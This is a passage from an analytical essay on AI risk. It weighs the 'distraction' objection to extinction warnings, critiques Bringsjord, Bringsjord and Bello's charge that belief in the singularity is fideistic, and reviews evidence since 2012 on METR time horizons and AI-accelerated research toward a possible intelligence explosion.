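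Against the second premise, they argue that attention is not always zero-sum, because discussing extinction can also draw attention to other risks. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make developers clean their training data, which might do nothing to prevent extinction. On balance, they consider the distraction claim "largely unsupported".

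That seems a fair verdict on the critics' evidence, but their claim could still be true. California's deepfake laws prove that legislators had not forgotten present harms, but they might have passed more such laws if they had heard less about extinction. The vetoed bill is slight evidence of distraction, since it took up legislators' time before it reached Newsom. Critics also need only one of the four effects, provided it changed what regulators looked at. And the reconstruction leaves out the simplest route to distraction, described in Undark, in which people who spend time and money on one subject have less for the other, whatever executives do. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

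### What happened when people read the warnings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks. Others saw five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much impact they would have.

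The table gives the estimated effect of the existential-risk headlines on these ratings.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

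The headlines made AI seem more capable of catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the lower three rows should be negative. Five of the six are positive, though only the +0.18 in Study 1 was still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (an adjusted P value of 0.051, against 0.05). Study 3, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check the earlier results, found a small rise instead. The P value of that rise implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, so the true effect in Study 3 could plausibly lie between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. That makes a fall as large as the one in Study 2 unlikely, at least among Americans, but a small one is still possible. The difference between the studies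 might be due to chance, or to the fact that half the participants in Study 2 were British. The paper's title is a little stronger than these results justify. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiments yet or published one with the opposite result. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme, while jobs and children were the strongest. This is indirect evidence that warnings of extinction are unlikely to distract the public from its other worries, since they may barely move people at all. The researchers, several of whom work for advocacy groups, were studying which message would mobilise people rather than whether one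 message weakens another.

### Ratings have no budget

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could rate both bias and extinction highly, but the same hour or dollar can't be spent on both. The control group read nothing, whereas a newspaper that drops a story about extinction prints something else in its place, perhaps a story about bias. Participants gave their opinions after reading a handful of headlines, so the experiments don't show what years of coverage do. They also don't measure how philosophers, funders and lawmakers divide their working time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves the question open for institutions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

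Asking people to choose among risks comes closer to measuring their priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a survey in which only 3% of researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. That threat evidently does not dominate researchers' concerns, but it could still dominate a government's agenda if the few who worry about it have better access to ministers than their colleagues do.

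### Following the money and the hours

Grant records would be a better test than opinions. Swoboda and colleagues point to continued funding for organisations that work on AI ethics, and some grants have grown. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, a few months after widespread news coverage of extinction risk, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. The annual amount rose from $114,000 to about $443,000. This is hard to reconcile with a collapse in funding, but it doesn't show what Ford would have given without that coverage, and foundations can take months to change their funding priorities.

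A good test would compare, over time, foundations that began to fund work on existential risk with similar ones that didn't. If grants for present harms from AI grew more slowly in the first group, that would support the distraction claim. The claim would fail if the new money came from donors who would never have funded work on bias, or from malaria budgets, even though in the latter case malaria research would have lost funding.

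Researchers could sort legislatures' bills and hearings by type of harm and count the hours spent on each type. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorts news coverage this way, using categories that range from environmental harm to the welfare of AI systems. Coxon's resignation might serve as a natural experiment, as the pandemic did for Sisco and colleagues, because it set off a burst of coverage of extinction. Researchers could compare committees' agendas before and after the resignation, provided they could separate its effect from that of other AI news at the time.

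Single cases are much harder to interpret. Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI", which Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised in the podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. Whether the panel drew attention from present dangers depends on what Sanders would otherwise have done with the time. Legislators may also guard against distraction once they have heard of it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a warning from the UK House of Lords that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and disinformation.

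Even clear evidence that attention had shifted to the distant danger would not settle whether it should have. That question, like the priority argument, depends partly on how likely the danger is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about existential risk from AI may make work on poverty, global health or climate change relatively more attractive. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion likely could welcome the same shift in attention.

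## Is belief in the singularity a matter of faith?

Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello think nobody has a good enough reason to believe the singularity will happen. In their chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses*, they call believers fideists, people who believe on faith, and doubt that anyone in science or engineering should take fideists seriously. They accuse believers of guessing, but they don't conclude that the singularity won't happen, just as they don't infer that their friends' religious beliefs are false because those friends lack good evidence for them.

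### Weighty, unseen and far off

The three authors class the singularity among claimed events they call "wutr", short for weighty, unseen and temporally removed. An event is weighty if rational people would greatly change their beliefs and behaviour on learning of it. It is unseen if nobody now alive can observe it or the beings involved in it. It is temporally removed if it lies outside the recent past and the immediate future. Their examples of temporally removed events include the First World War, the death of Adolf Hitler, an earthquake that drops much of California into the Pacific, and the arrival in 2020 of aliens more intelligent than most Norwegians.

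Their model cases are the miracles in the Christian creeds, such as the virgin birth and the Resurrection, which have occupied Western philosophers more than any other wutr events. A miracle has to matter, so few people would use the word if a particle in an empty corner of the universe briefly broke the laws of physics. The authors say they do not consider the singularity supernatural. But like the Resurrection, it is momentous, distant in time and unseen, and they think a believer in either owes the same sort of justification.

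Bringsjord and his co-authors define the singularity as the arrival, in less than a century, of machines vastly more intelligent than people. They consider a century generous compared with earlier forecasts, such as the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's date of 2021. They know that Chalmers allows centuries but consider that too long for a claim about the foreseeable future, so the belief they test is bolder than the one he defended.

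### Grading the reasons

To grade reasons for belief, they borrow a nine-point scale from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. It runs from "certainly false" to "certain". At the midpoint a claim is "counterbalanced", which means that a rational person would bet neither for it nor against it. Four levels lie above the midpoint:

- Probable: more likely true than false.
- Beyond reasonable doubt: well enough supported to convict someone of murder.
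- Evident: as clear as a coffee cup in plain view.
- Certain: on a par with 1 = 1 or "I exist".

The authors then describe three views about what belief in a wutr event requires. A rationalist demands a deductively valid argument. Strong rationalism requires every premise to be certain, moderate rationalism requires every premise to be at least evident, and weak rationalism accepts premises that are merely probable. An empiricist demands that someone with normal senses perceive the event or the beings in it, but may add valid deductions from those perceptions. A fideist holds that people ought to believe despite having little or no evidence. Every argument for the fideist's belief contains at least one premise that is counterbalanced or worse. One such premise is enough to weaken the whole argument because of the weakest-link principle, which the authors put "barbarically": an argument is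 only as strong as its weakest link.

They describe strong rationalism as their own view, but it is hard to live by. The First World War was weighty, it ended more than a century ago, and nobody alive can observe it now. The evidence for it consists of letters, graves, films and official records, none of which is certain in the way that 1 = 1 is. A strong rationalist should therefore not believe that the war happened, although a weak rationalist can.

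The empiricist view can't justify predictions, because nobody can perceive an event that has not happened yet. A geologist who expects a severe Californian earthquake within the century can only argue from premises about how often the fault has slipped, and those premises are at best very probable. If this geologist isn't a fideist, weak or moderate rationalism must be enough to justify the prediction. The question is whether weak rationalism also covers a prediction as uncertain as the singularity.

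### How the argument fares on the scale

The authors restate Chalmers' argument but omit the phrase "absent defeaters" and his time limits. They quote Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine as support for the extension premise. The passage fits the amplification premise better, since Good's machine already far surpasses every human when it starts designing others.

They don't dispute the argument's logic, and direct most of their criticism at the equivalence premise, that there will be AI. To show that this premise isn't certain, they describe a scenario in which human minds do something no ordinary computer can do and engineers only ever build ordinary computers. If the scenario contains no contradiction, the premise does not follow from logic and mathematics alone.

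This is correct, but it would work against almost any claim. There is a consistent story in which the First World War never took place and the letters and films are forgeries. The authors also say that the same reasoning keeps all three premises below "beyond reasonable doubt". But a story has to be more than consistent to raise a reasonable doubt. A juror can consistently imagine that the defendant's secret twin committed the murder, and should still convict. The story also doesn't count against the other two premises. Both begin with "if", and a world in which nobody ever builds AI is not a counterexample to a claim about what would follow if somebody did.

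They argue that the equivalence premise is not evident either, because nobody perceives anything that supports it. In 2012 a toddler could still hold a conversation far better than any machine. No machine could write a program to compute an arbitrary function from its mathematical description, even for functions as simple as those in an introductory programming course. These were fair observations at the time, though machines have since become far better at both tasks. Vinge thought the programming challenge was already within reach of 2012 software, at least if people had to meet the same standard.

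Bringsjord and his co-authors acknowledge that a believer can still avoid the charge of faith by claiming only that the premises are probable. They say they had not seen such humility among people who proclaim the coming of superintelligent machines. But in the same book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked at the institute most closely associated with the singularity, claim only "a substantial chance" of human-level AI before 2100 and "a good chance" that vastly superhuman AI would follow. Chalmers had also hedged his forecast.

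The authors argue against the humbler believer that AI is about as old as Aristotle's logic, and that after more than two thousand years and with extremely fast hardware, no machine can program as well as a mediocre novice. They admit that "this isn't much of an argument", and Laplace's rule of succession shows why. The rule estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failures so far, assuming an unknown chance that stays the same every year. After 2,300 years of failure, it gives about a 4% chance of success in the next hundred years. Muehlhauser and Salamon start counting from the Dartmouth conference of 1956, where AI began as a field of research. After 56 years of failure, the rule gives about 64%. The rule is crude, because researchers put far more effort into AI in some years than in others, but 1956 is clearly the better starting point because computers didn't exist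 in Aristotle's time.

Their last objection to the humbler believer is that nobody can say how greater-than-human intelligence differs from human intelligence. This objection concerns the meaning of the belief, so it would stand however good the evidence became.

### Three premises at 0.8

Suppose a believer gives the equivalence premise a probability of 0.8, the extension premise 0.8 if the equivalence premise is true, and the amplification premise 0.8 if both of the others are true. The probability that all three are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. None of the premises is certain, evident or beyond reasonable doubt, yet the conclusion is slightly more likely than not. Its probability could be higher, because machines might become superintelligent by another route, for instance if biologically enhanced humans designed them directly.

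The table repeats the calculation for other values. It counts anything above 0.5 as "probable" on Chisholm's scale.

| Probability of each premise | Probability that all three are true | Does weak rationalism permit belief? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | No |
| 0.22 | 0.01 | No |

The row for 0.70 shows that the weakest-link principle is too lenient. Each premise is probable, so a weak rationalist may believe the conclusion, although the argument gives it only about one chance in three. An argument can support its conclusion no better than its weakest premise, and can support it much less, because the doubts add up. The three authors would have had a stronger case if they had multiplied the probabilities. They could have said that a believer needs to be almost 80% sure of each premise before the argument makes the singularity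 as likely as not, and then asked whether anyone had good reason to be that sure of the amplification premise.

Multiplying the probabilities also shows why belief in the singularity should be treated as a matter of degree. If someone gives each premise a probability of 0.8, the argument supports considering AI++ slightly more likely than not. Being sure of it goes far beyond the argument, and "faith" is a reasonable word for the difference. The chapter's charge of fideism is therefore fair against people who announce the singularity as a fact, with a date, as some do.

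The objection has little force against Chalmers, who concludes only that there will be a singularity "absent defeaters". If the chance that no defeater intervenes is also 0.8, the probability of an actual singularity drops from 0.51 to 0.41, which makes it less likely than not even for someone who accepts his conclusion. Requiring it to happen within a century lowers the probability further.

Someone who holds only that the possibility deserves study is even further from fideism. If each of the three premises has a probability of 0.22, well below counterbalanced, the argument gives the conclusion a probability of about 1%. Chalmers thought that at this probability, a hundred people should be thinking hard about a singularity. Someone who supports study at these odds does not believe that a singularity will happen and would willingly bet against it, much as people who buy fire insurance don't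 expect their houses to burn down.

The authors come close to this point in a footnote on Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the loss from not believing might be infinite. They set it aside as a special kind of fideism. But Chalmers asks only that a few people spend time thinking about the singularity, which, unlike making themselves believe in it, requires no self-deception.

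### A failed argument is not an act of faith

Bringsjord and his two co-authors argue by elimination. They hold that belief in a wutr (weighty, unseen and temporally removed) event must be rationalist, empiricist or fideist, and that belief in the singularity is fideist because it is neither of the first two. This overlooks people who try to be rationalists and fail. A student whose proof contains a mistake has not proved the theorem, but has not decided to believe it on faith either.

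The chapter's own example of a real fideist, the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, recommended embracing claims that reason rejects, including the claim that Abraham was obliged both to kill his son Isaac and not to kill him. Chalmers' case is very different, because a false premise in his argument would only be a mistake.

An earlier version of the charge used "fideist" in a sense closer to the usual one. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, an abstract for the planned chapter, Bringsjord and Bringsjord defined fideists as people who think one should believe without any evidence, or even because the evidence points the other way. That describes almost nobody in the debate. The published chapter changed "no evidence" to "little or no evidence" and explained this as every argument having a weak premise, a definition that is much easier to meet. The abstract also ended more harshly,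 saying that belief in the singularity is "a religious view of the lowest order" or else not worth taking seriously.

"Fideism" was an awkward choice of word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Catholic theologians have come to use it largely as a term of abuse. The early Christian writer Tertullian did not use the words "I believe because it is absurd," for which people often cite him as a textbook fideist, and the encyclopedia notes that modern scholars do not regard him as an enemy of reason.

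According to a footnote in the chapter, Selmer Bringsjord himself predicted in 1992 that a machine would pass the Turing test, though he didn't say when. The prediction seems sensible, but a strong rationalist shouldn't believe it without a proof.

### Vinge and Anissimov reply

*Singularity Hypotheses* includes two short replies after the chapter. Vinge accepts that the singularity is weighty, unseen and temporally removed, but this doesn't trouble him. He says nobody should be surprised that there are no examples of superintelligence yet, and that a singularity will be temporally removed until it happens. He thinks pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics, and that scientists should combine reasoning with experiments that "disprove as much as possible as quickly as possible", but they can rarely do this with technology that doesn't exist yet. He recommends that planners write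 several scenarios, decide what early symptoms each would have, and watch for them.

In one scenario, machines might match a good engineer and then stop improving, while in another they might take over more and more of the work of designing their successors. A planner doesn't need to believe either, only to know which measurements would favour one over the other and to change plans when those measurements come in. This is a good answer on behalf of planners, and it suggests a better test for fideism than the chapter's. The test is whether believers can say what they would have to see in the next ten years to become less confident.

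Vinge also says that some of the people involved may be "somewhat fideistic", and "that's fine", because without a little faith among entrepreneurs the world would have fewer failures but would lose or postpone many wonderful inventions. This defence applies to people who build things, because an entrepreneur who overrates their chances may still benefit others by trying, whereas a forecaster who overrates a probability just makes a worse forecast. The defence is also weaker here because most entrepreneurs who fail lose their own and their investors' money, whereas Chalmers thought an intelligence explosion could end the human race.

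The futurist Michael Anissimov replies that the substance of the chapter lies in a single paragraph, which tells the story about minds that outdo ordinary computers, and that he can't tell what the story is based on. He cites cognitive science and Occam's razor to support the view that the brain is a kind of computer. He suspects that the three authors are influenced by human exceptionalism, a feeling that people have something special that no machine could copy, which leads those who share it to look for arguments afterwards. He points out that people once thought that an immaterial soul moved the body and that humans stood apart from the animals, and that science has replaced both ideas.

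Anissimov's objection partly fails. The authors needed only a consistent story to show that the equivalence premise isn't certain, and evidence from cognitive science can't make a story inconsistent. His evidence does count against their further claim that the story raises a reasonable doubt. The remark about exceptionalism is weaker, because a record of humans overrating their uniqueness is some reason to distrust the next such claim but doesn't show that it is false. If it is fair to ask what feelings drive the sceptics, it must also be fair to ask what feelings drive the believers.

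### The other charge: that it looks like religion

The editors of *Singularity Hypotheses* group the fideism chapter with one by the philosopher Diane Proudfoot, as work that treats most writing on the singularity as theological. But Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello object to the evidence for the belief, while Proudfoot argues that its content is religious, or nearly so. The fideism chapter uses miracles only as model cases, and its objection would also apply to a belief that resembled no religion.

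Proudfoot criticizes Kurzweil, Tipler, Bostrom and the roboticist Hans Moravec, whom she calls techno-supernaturalists because they expect technology to provide what religions promise. They hope people will survive death as software, and some expect future machines to reconstruct everyone who has ever lived, which amounts to a resurrection of the dead. Bostrom writes of a "surpassing bliss" that ordinary humans can't imagine. Proudfoot compares this with the medieval rabbi Moses Maimonides's view that nobody on earth could comprehend the bliss of the world to come. She also asks why a vastly superior machine would bother to bring people back. Tipler answers that it would feel obliged to its "ultimate parents", but she replies that it might feel no more obligation to humans than humans feel to millipedes.

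Much of Proudfoot's chapter concerns whether the copy would be the same person. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of information, so anything with the right pattern is that person. Suppose someone dies and engineers run two copies of their pattern, one in a computer and one in a robot on a distant planet. Each copy is then the same person as the one who died, so the two copies must be the same person as each other, although they are in different places and having different experiences. She considers several ways to avoid this result and finds none that clearly preserves the promise of survival.

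This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to live for ever as software, but Chalmers' argument doesn't depend on that hope, since there could be AI++ even if nobody survived death in any form. Proudfoot says less about machine intelligence, but she does point out that faster chips give no reason to expect proportionally faster thought. Chalmers had already rejected forecasts from hardware on similar grounds.

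Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compared Kurzweil's predictions with those of popular evangelical writers such as Hal Lindsey. Lindsey told readers in 1970 that the events of the end times could all take place within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. In Lindsey's account, Christ would carry believers off and give them new bodies that never age, and after further upheavals he would remake the cosmos atom by atom. Kurzweil also predicts that humanity and the cosmos will be transformed in stages, starting within a generation. Cole-Turner considers the two visions "profoundly different in important ways". To explain what they share, he suggests that centuries of religion may have taught people to expect a future utterly unlike the present, or that singularity enthusiasts may be inventing a new religion to replace the old ones.

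In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci makes the stronger claim that belief in transcendently intelligent computers and uploaded minds results from Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. He notes that other approaches are common in Japan, as one would expect if he is right. Geraci and Robinson trace the structure of Moravec's and Kurzweil's claims to texts such as the Book of Revelation, though they also report Noreen Herzfeld's view that these futurists' promises conflict with most Christian ideas of transcendence. The anthropologist Beth Singler found religious themes and stories even in communities that are openly atheist, ridicule religion and aim to perfect human reason, which suggests that people can adopt the form of a religious idea without noticing its source.

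According to Geraci's definition, which Cole-Turner quotes, an apocalyptic view of AI has four parts: a world divided in two, a sense of alienation from it, a new and transcendent world to come, and purified bodies for the people who live there. Chalmers' argument that there will be AI++ has none of these in its premises or conclusion, though he discusses uploading elsewhere in the article. His argument also allows centuries for the whole process, whereas Lindsey and Kurzweil each predict a great event within his own lifetime, which is the feature of their predictions that most suggests wishful thinking.

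### When a belief's origin matters

Rejecting a claim because of where the belief came from is the genetic fallacy. The astronomer Johannes Kepler looked for mathematical laws in the motions of the planets partly because he thought God had designed them. His laws describe the orbits very well, and an atheist can check them with a telescope. Proudfoot suggests that belief in the singularity may be a way of coping with the fear of death, but she avoids the fallacy by adding that this does not make the belief false.

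Resemblance to religious prophecy is also weak evidence that a belief rests on faith, because almost any forecast of sudden and enormous change will remind someone of Revelation, whether it ends in paradise or in ruin. Lindsey took the fire and brimstone of ancient prophecy to mean nuclear weapons. A nuclear war would look much like the prophecies, but nobody concludes that physicists who warn of one are relying on faith.

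The origin of a belief does matter when the belief is used as evidence. Most people can't judge the case for brain emulation, so they rely on what experts think. Suppose that a careful expert would come to expect a singularity with probability 0.6 if one is coming and 0.2 if it isn't. A listener who starts at even odds and learns that the expert expects one should then move to 0.75. Now suppose there is an even chance that the expert would expect one regardless, because they long to live for ever. The two probabilities become 0.8 and 0.6, and the listener should move only to about 0.57. Discovering the possible bias removes most of the support that the expert's opinion gave, but it can't push the listener below 0.5, because the expert's wish to live for ever isn't evidence against the singularity.

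The comparison with religion is a good reason to discount enthusiasm about the singularity, and Kurzweil's dates in particular. It is a much weaker objection to an argument with numbered premises, since anyone can check those without asking what its author hopes for. It is somewhat stronger where Chalmers relies on his own judgement, as he does when he puts the probability of human-level AI by 2100 above one-half. He doesn't calculate that number, so a reader can reasonably ask what it is based on, as they could with a sceptic's estimate.

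The best evidence of faith is how a person responds to problems with their view. Kurzweil grants that if engineers copied his mind while he was alive, the copy would not be him, even if they then destroyed the original, but his theory of persons implies that it would be. Proudfoot quotes him as saying that his "personal philosophy" remains the same despite such dilemmas, and she reasonably calls that faith. Chalmers, however, gave his argument from evolution a smaller role after Shulman and Bostrom found a weakness in it. A harder test would be whether he lowered his probability for a singularity if brain emulation also ran into problems.

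## What evidence for an intelligence explosion has appeared since 2012?

In *Singularity Hypotheses*, Bringsjord and his co-authors said that nothing people could perceive in 2012 gave them reason to expect human-level machines. They saw "paralysis" rather than steady advance, since no machine could yet write a program from the mathematical definition of a function.

### A program from a formula

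Taken literally, the task is impossible for people as well as machines. The three authors asked for a program for an "arbitrary" function, but mathematicians can define functions that no program computes. Let *h*(*n*) be 1 if the *n*th program in a list of all possible programs eventually stops, and 0 if it runs for ever. Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program computes *h*. Other functions do have a program, even a very short one, but nobody knows which program it is. Let *f*(*n*) be 1 if the decimal expansion of π contains *n* sevens in a row, and 0 if it doesn't. If runs of every length occur, the right program always prints 1. If the longest run has length *k*, the right program prints 1 for *n* up to *k* and 0 for larger *n*.

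Their introductory-course version is fairer. A typical function is σ(*n*), the sum of the numbers that divide *n*, so σ(6) = 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 12. The program tries every number from 1 to *n* and adds up those that divide *n*. AI systems now write programs like this from the formula alone. Anyone can check this by typing in a formula and running the resulting program, so it is evidence that people can perceive. AI systems also write much longer programs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them.

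This removes a fact the three authors relied on when they called human-level AI "highly unlikely". It doesn't prove the equivalence premise, since a machine could program better than a student and still fail at much of what an average person does. Nor does it show that people who believed in the singularity in 2012 had good reasons, since a prediction can come true even if it was made for bad ones.

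### How close are machines to human level?

The best-known measurements come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long people take to do the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed this horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year.

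Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

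The human times are uncertain too, because few people attempt each task and some fail. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At four months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 amounts to about five months of progress, which matters to someone planning for next year but hardly at all to Chalmers, who allowed centuries. The doubling time might still be wrong if METR's more skilled testers tended to take the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

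A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added longer, more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that AI manages much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. He also says that between June and October, the length of the tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than influential forecasts implied.

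These results are stronger evidence against forecasts that machines will soon replace researchers than against the equivalence premise. That premise requires only the level of an average human, who can't design a useful test for an AI system either. But it also requires breadth of ability, which software tasks can't establish, however long they are.

The fideism chapter said Turing's prediction that machines would match people in conversation by 2000 had fallen "completely flat". In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) reported a controlled test in which judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona, judges took it for the person 73% of the time, compared with 23% for Eliza, a program from the 1960s. Machines have now matched people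 in short conversations, later than Turing predicted, but a five-minute chat is little evidence of whether a machine could do a person's job for a week.

### Machines that help to build their successors

The extension and amplification premises are harder to test because they concern what happens after human-level AI exists. But people can observe whether today's systems speed up work on the next ones. Much of the evidence comes from the companies building them. Chan and colleagues and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collect the figures below, all self-reported.

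| Company | What it measured | Change | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI wrote | Low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 | Chan and colleagues |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August | Chan and colleagues |
| Anthropic | How often its model made better research decisions than people | 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues |
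| OpenAI | Share of research computing power spent on running AI to write code | A hundredfold rise in six months, as of July 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues |

Most of these figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it speeds up research. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true for only about half of the work that leads to a better model, the whole job would take 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or about 0.54, of the original time, and progress would be about 1.85 times as fast. The other half, which might consist of waiting for experiments to finish, would limit the gain.

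To make an outside estimate of the speed-up, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

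In September Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR's central figures don't contradict this. If AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9 in a rate of 1.9, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Applying the same 80% to the whole confidence interval gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4, which includes a doubling. Anthropic's own estimates were also rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and at 1.7 in the documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5. METR explained that its own figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

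METR and Anthropic disagree more about July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR's estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is.

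Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the details might help others go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable motive, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgement.

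### Does the process feed itself?

In an intelligence explosion, each improvement must make further improvements come quickly enough to outweigh their growing difficulty, so a year of faster progress does not by itself amount to one. I. J. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because the difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

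They ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in the number of human researchers or the supply of computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

*r* × *e* × *c* > 1

Here *r* is the return to research, the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Algorithms are more efficient when they need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. The variable *e* is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index, and *c* is how strongly capability responds to efficiency, which they estimate at about 6.5. So *e* must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, which means that each extra point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

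Nobody has measured *e* directly. Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since claimed a fourfold gain in productivity, which works out at about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

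That conclusion depends heavily on *r*. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three subfields of AI research, and a higher return lowers the threshold for an intelligence explosion.

| Return to research (*r*) | Gain needed per point | Does a gain of 9% meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15% | No |
| 1.2 | 13% | No |
| 1.9 | 8% | Yes |

The claimed fourfold gain would be just enough at the top of that range. If the true gain was only twofold, or about 4% per point, it would fall well short in every row. In the October polls, however, staff reported twice the benefit they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, which would meet the 15% bar if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher. But METR considers these polls very weak evidence, and people who save time on their own tasks don't necessarily speed up the company's research by the same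 factor.

Chan's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI took over all AI research, *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else slowed progress.

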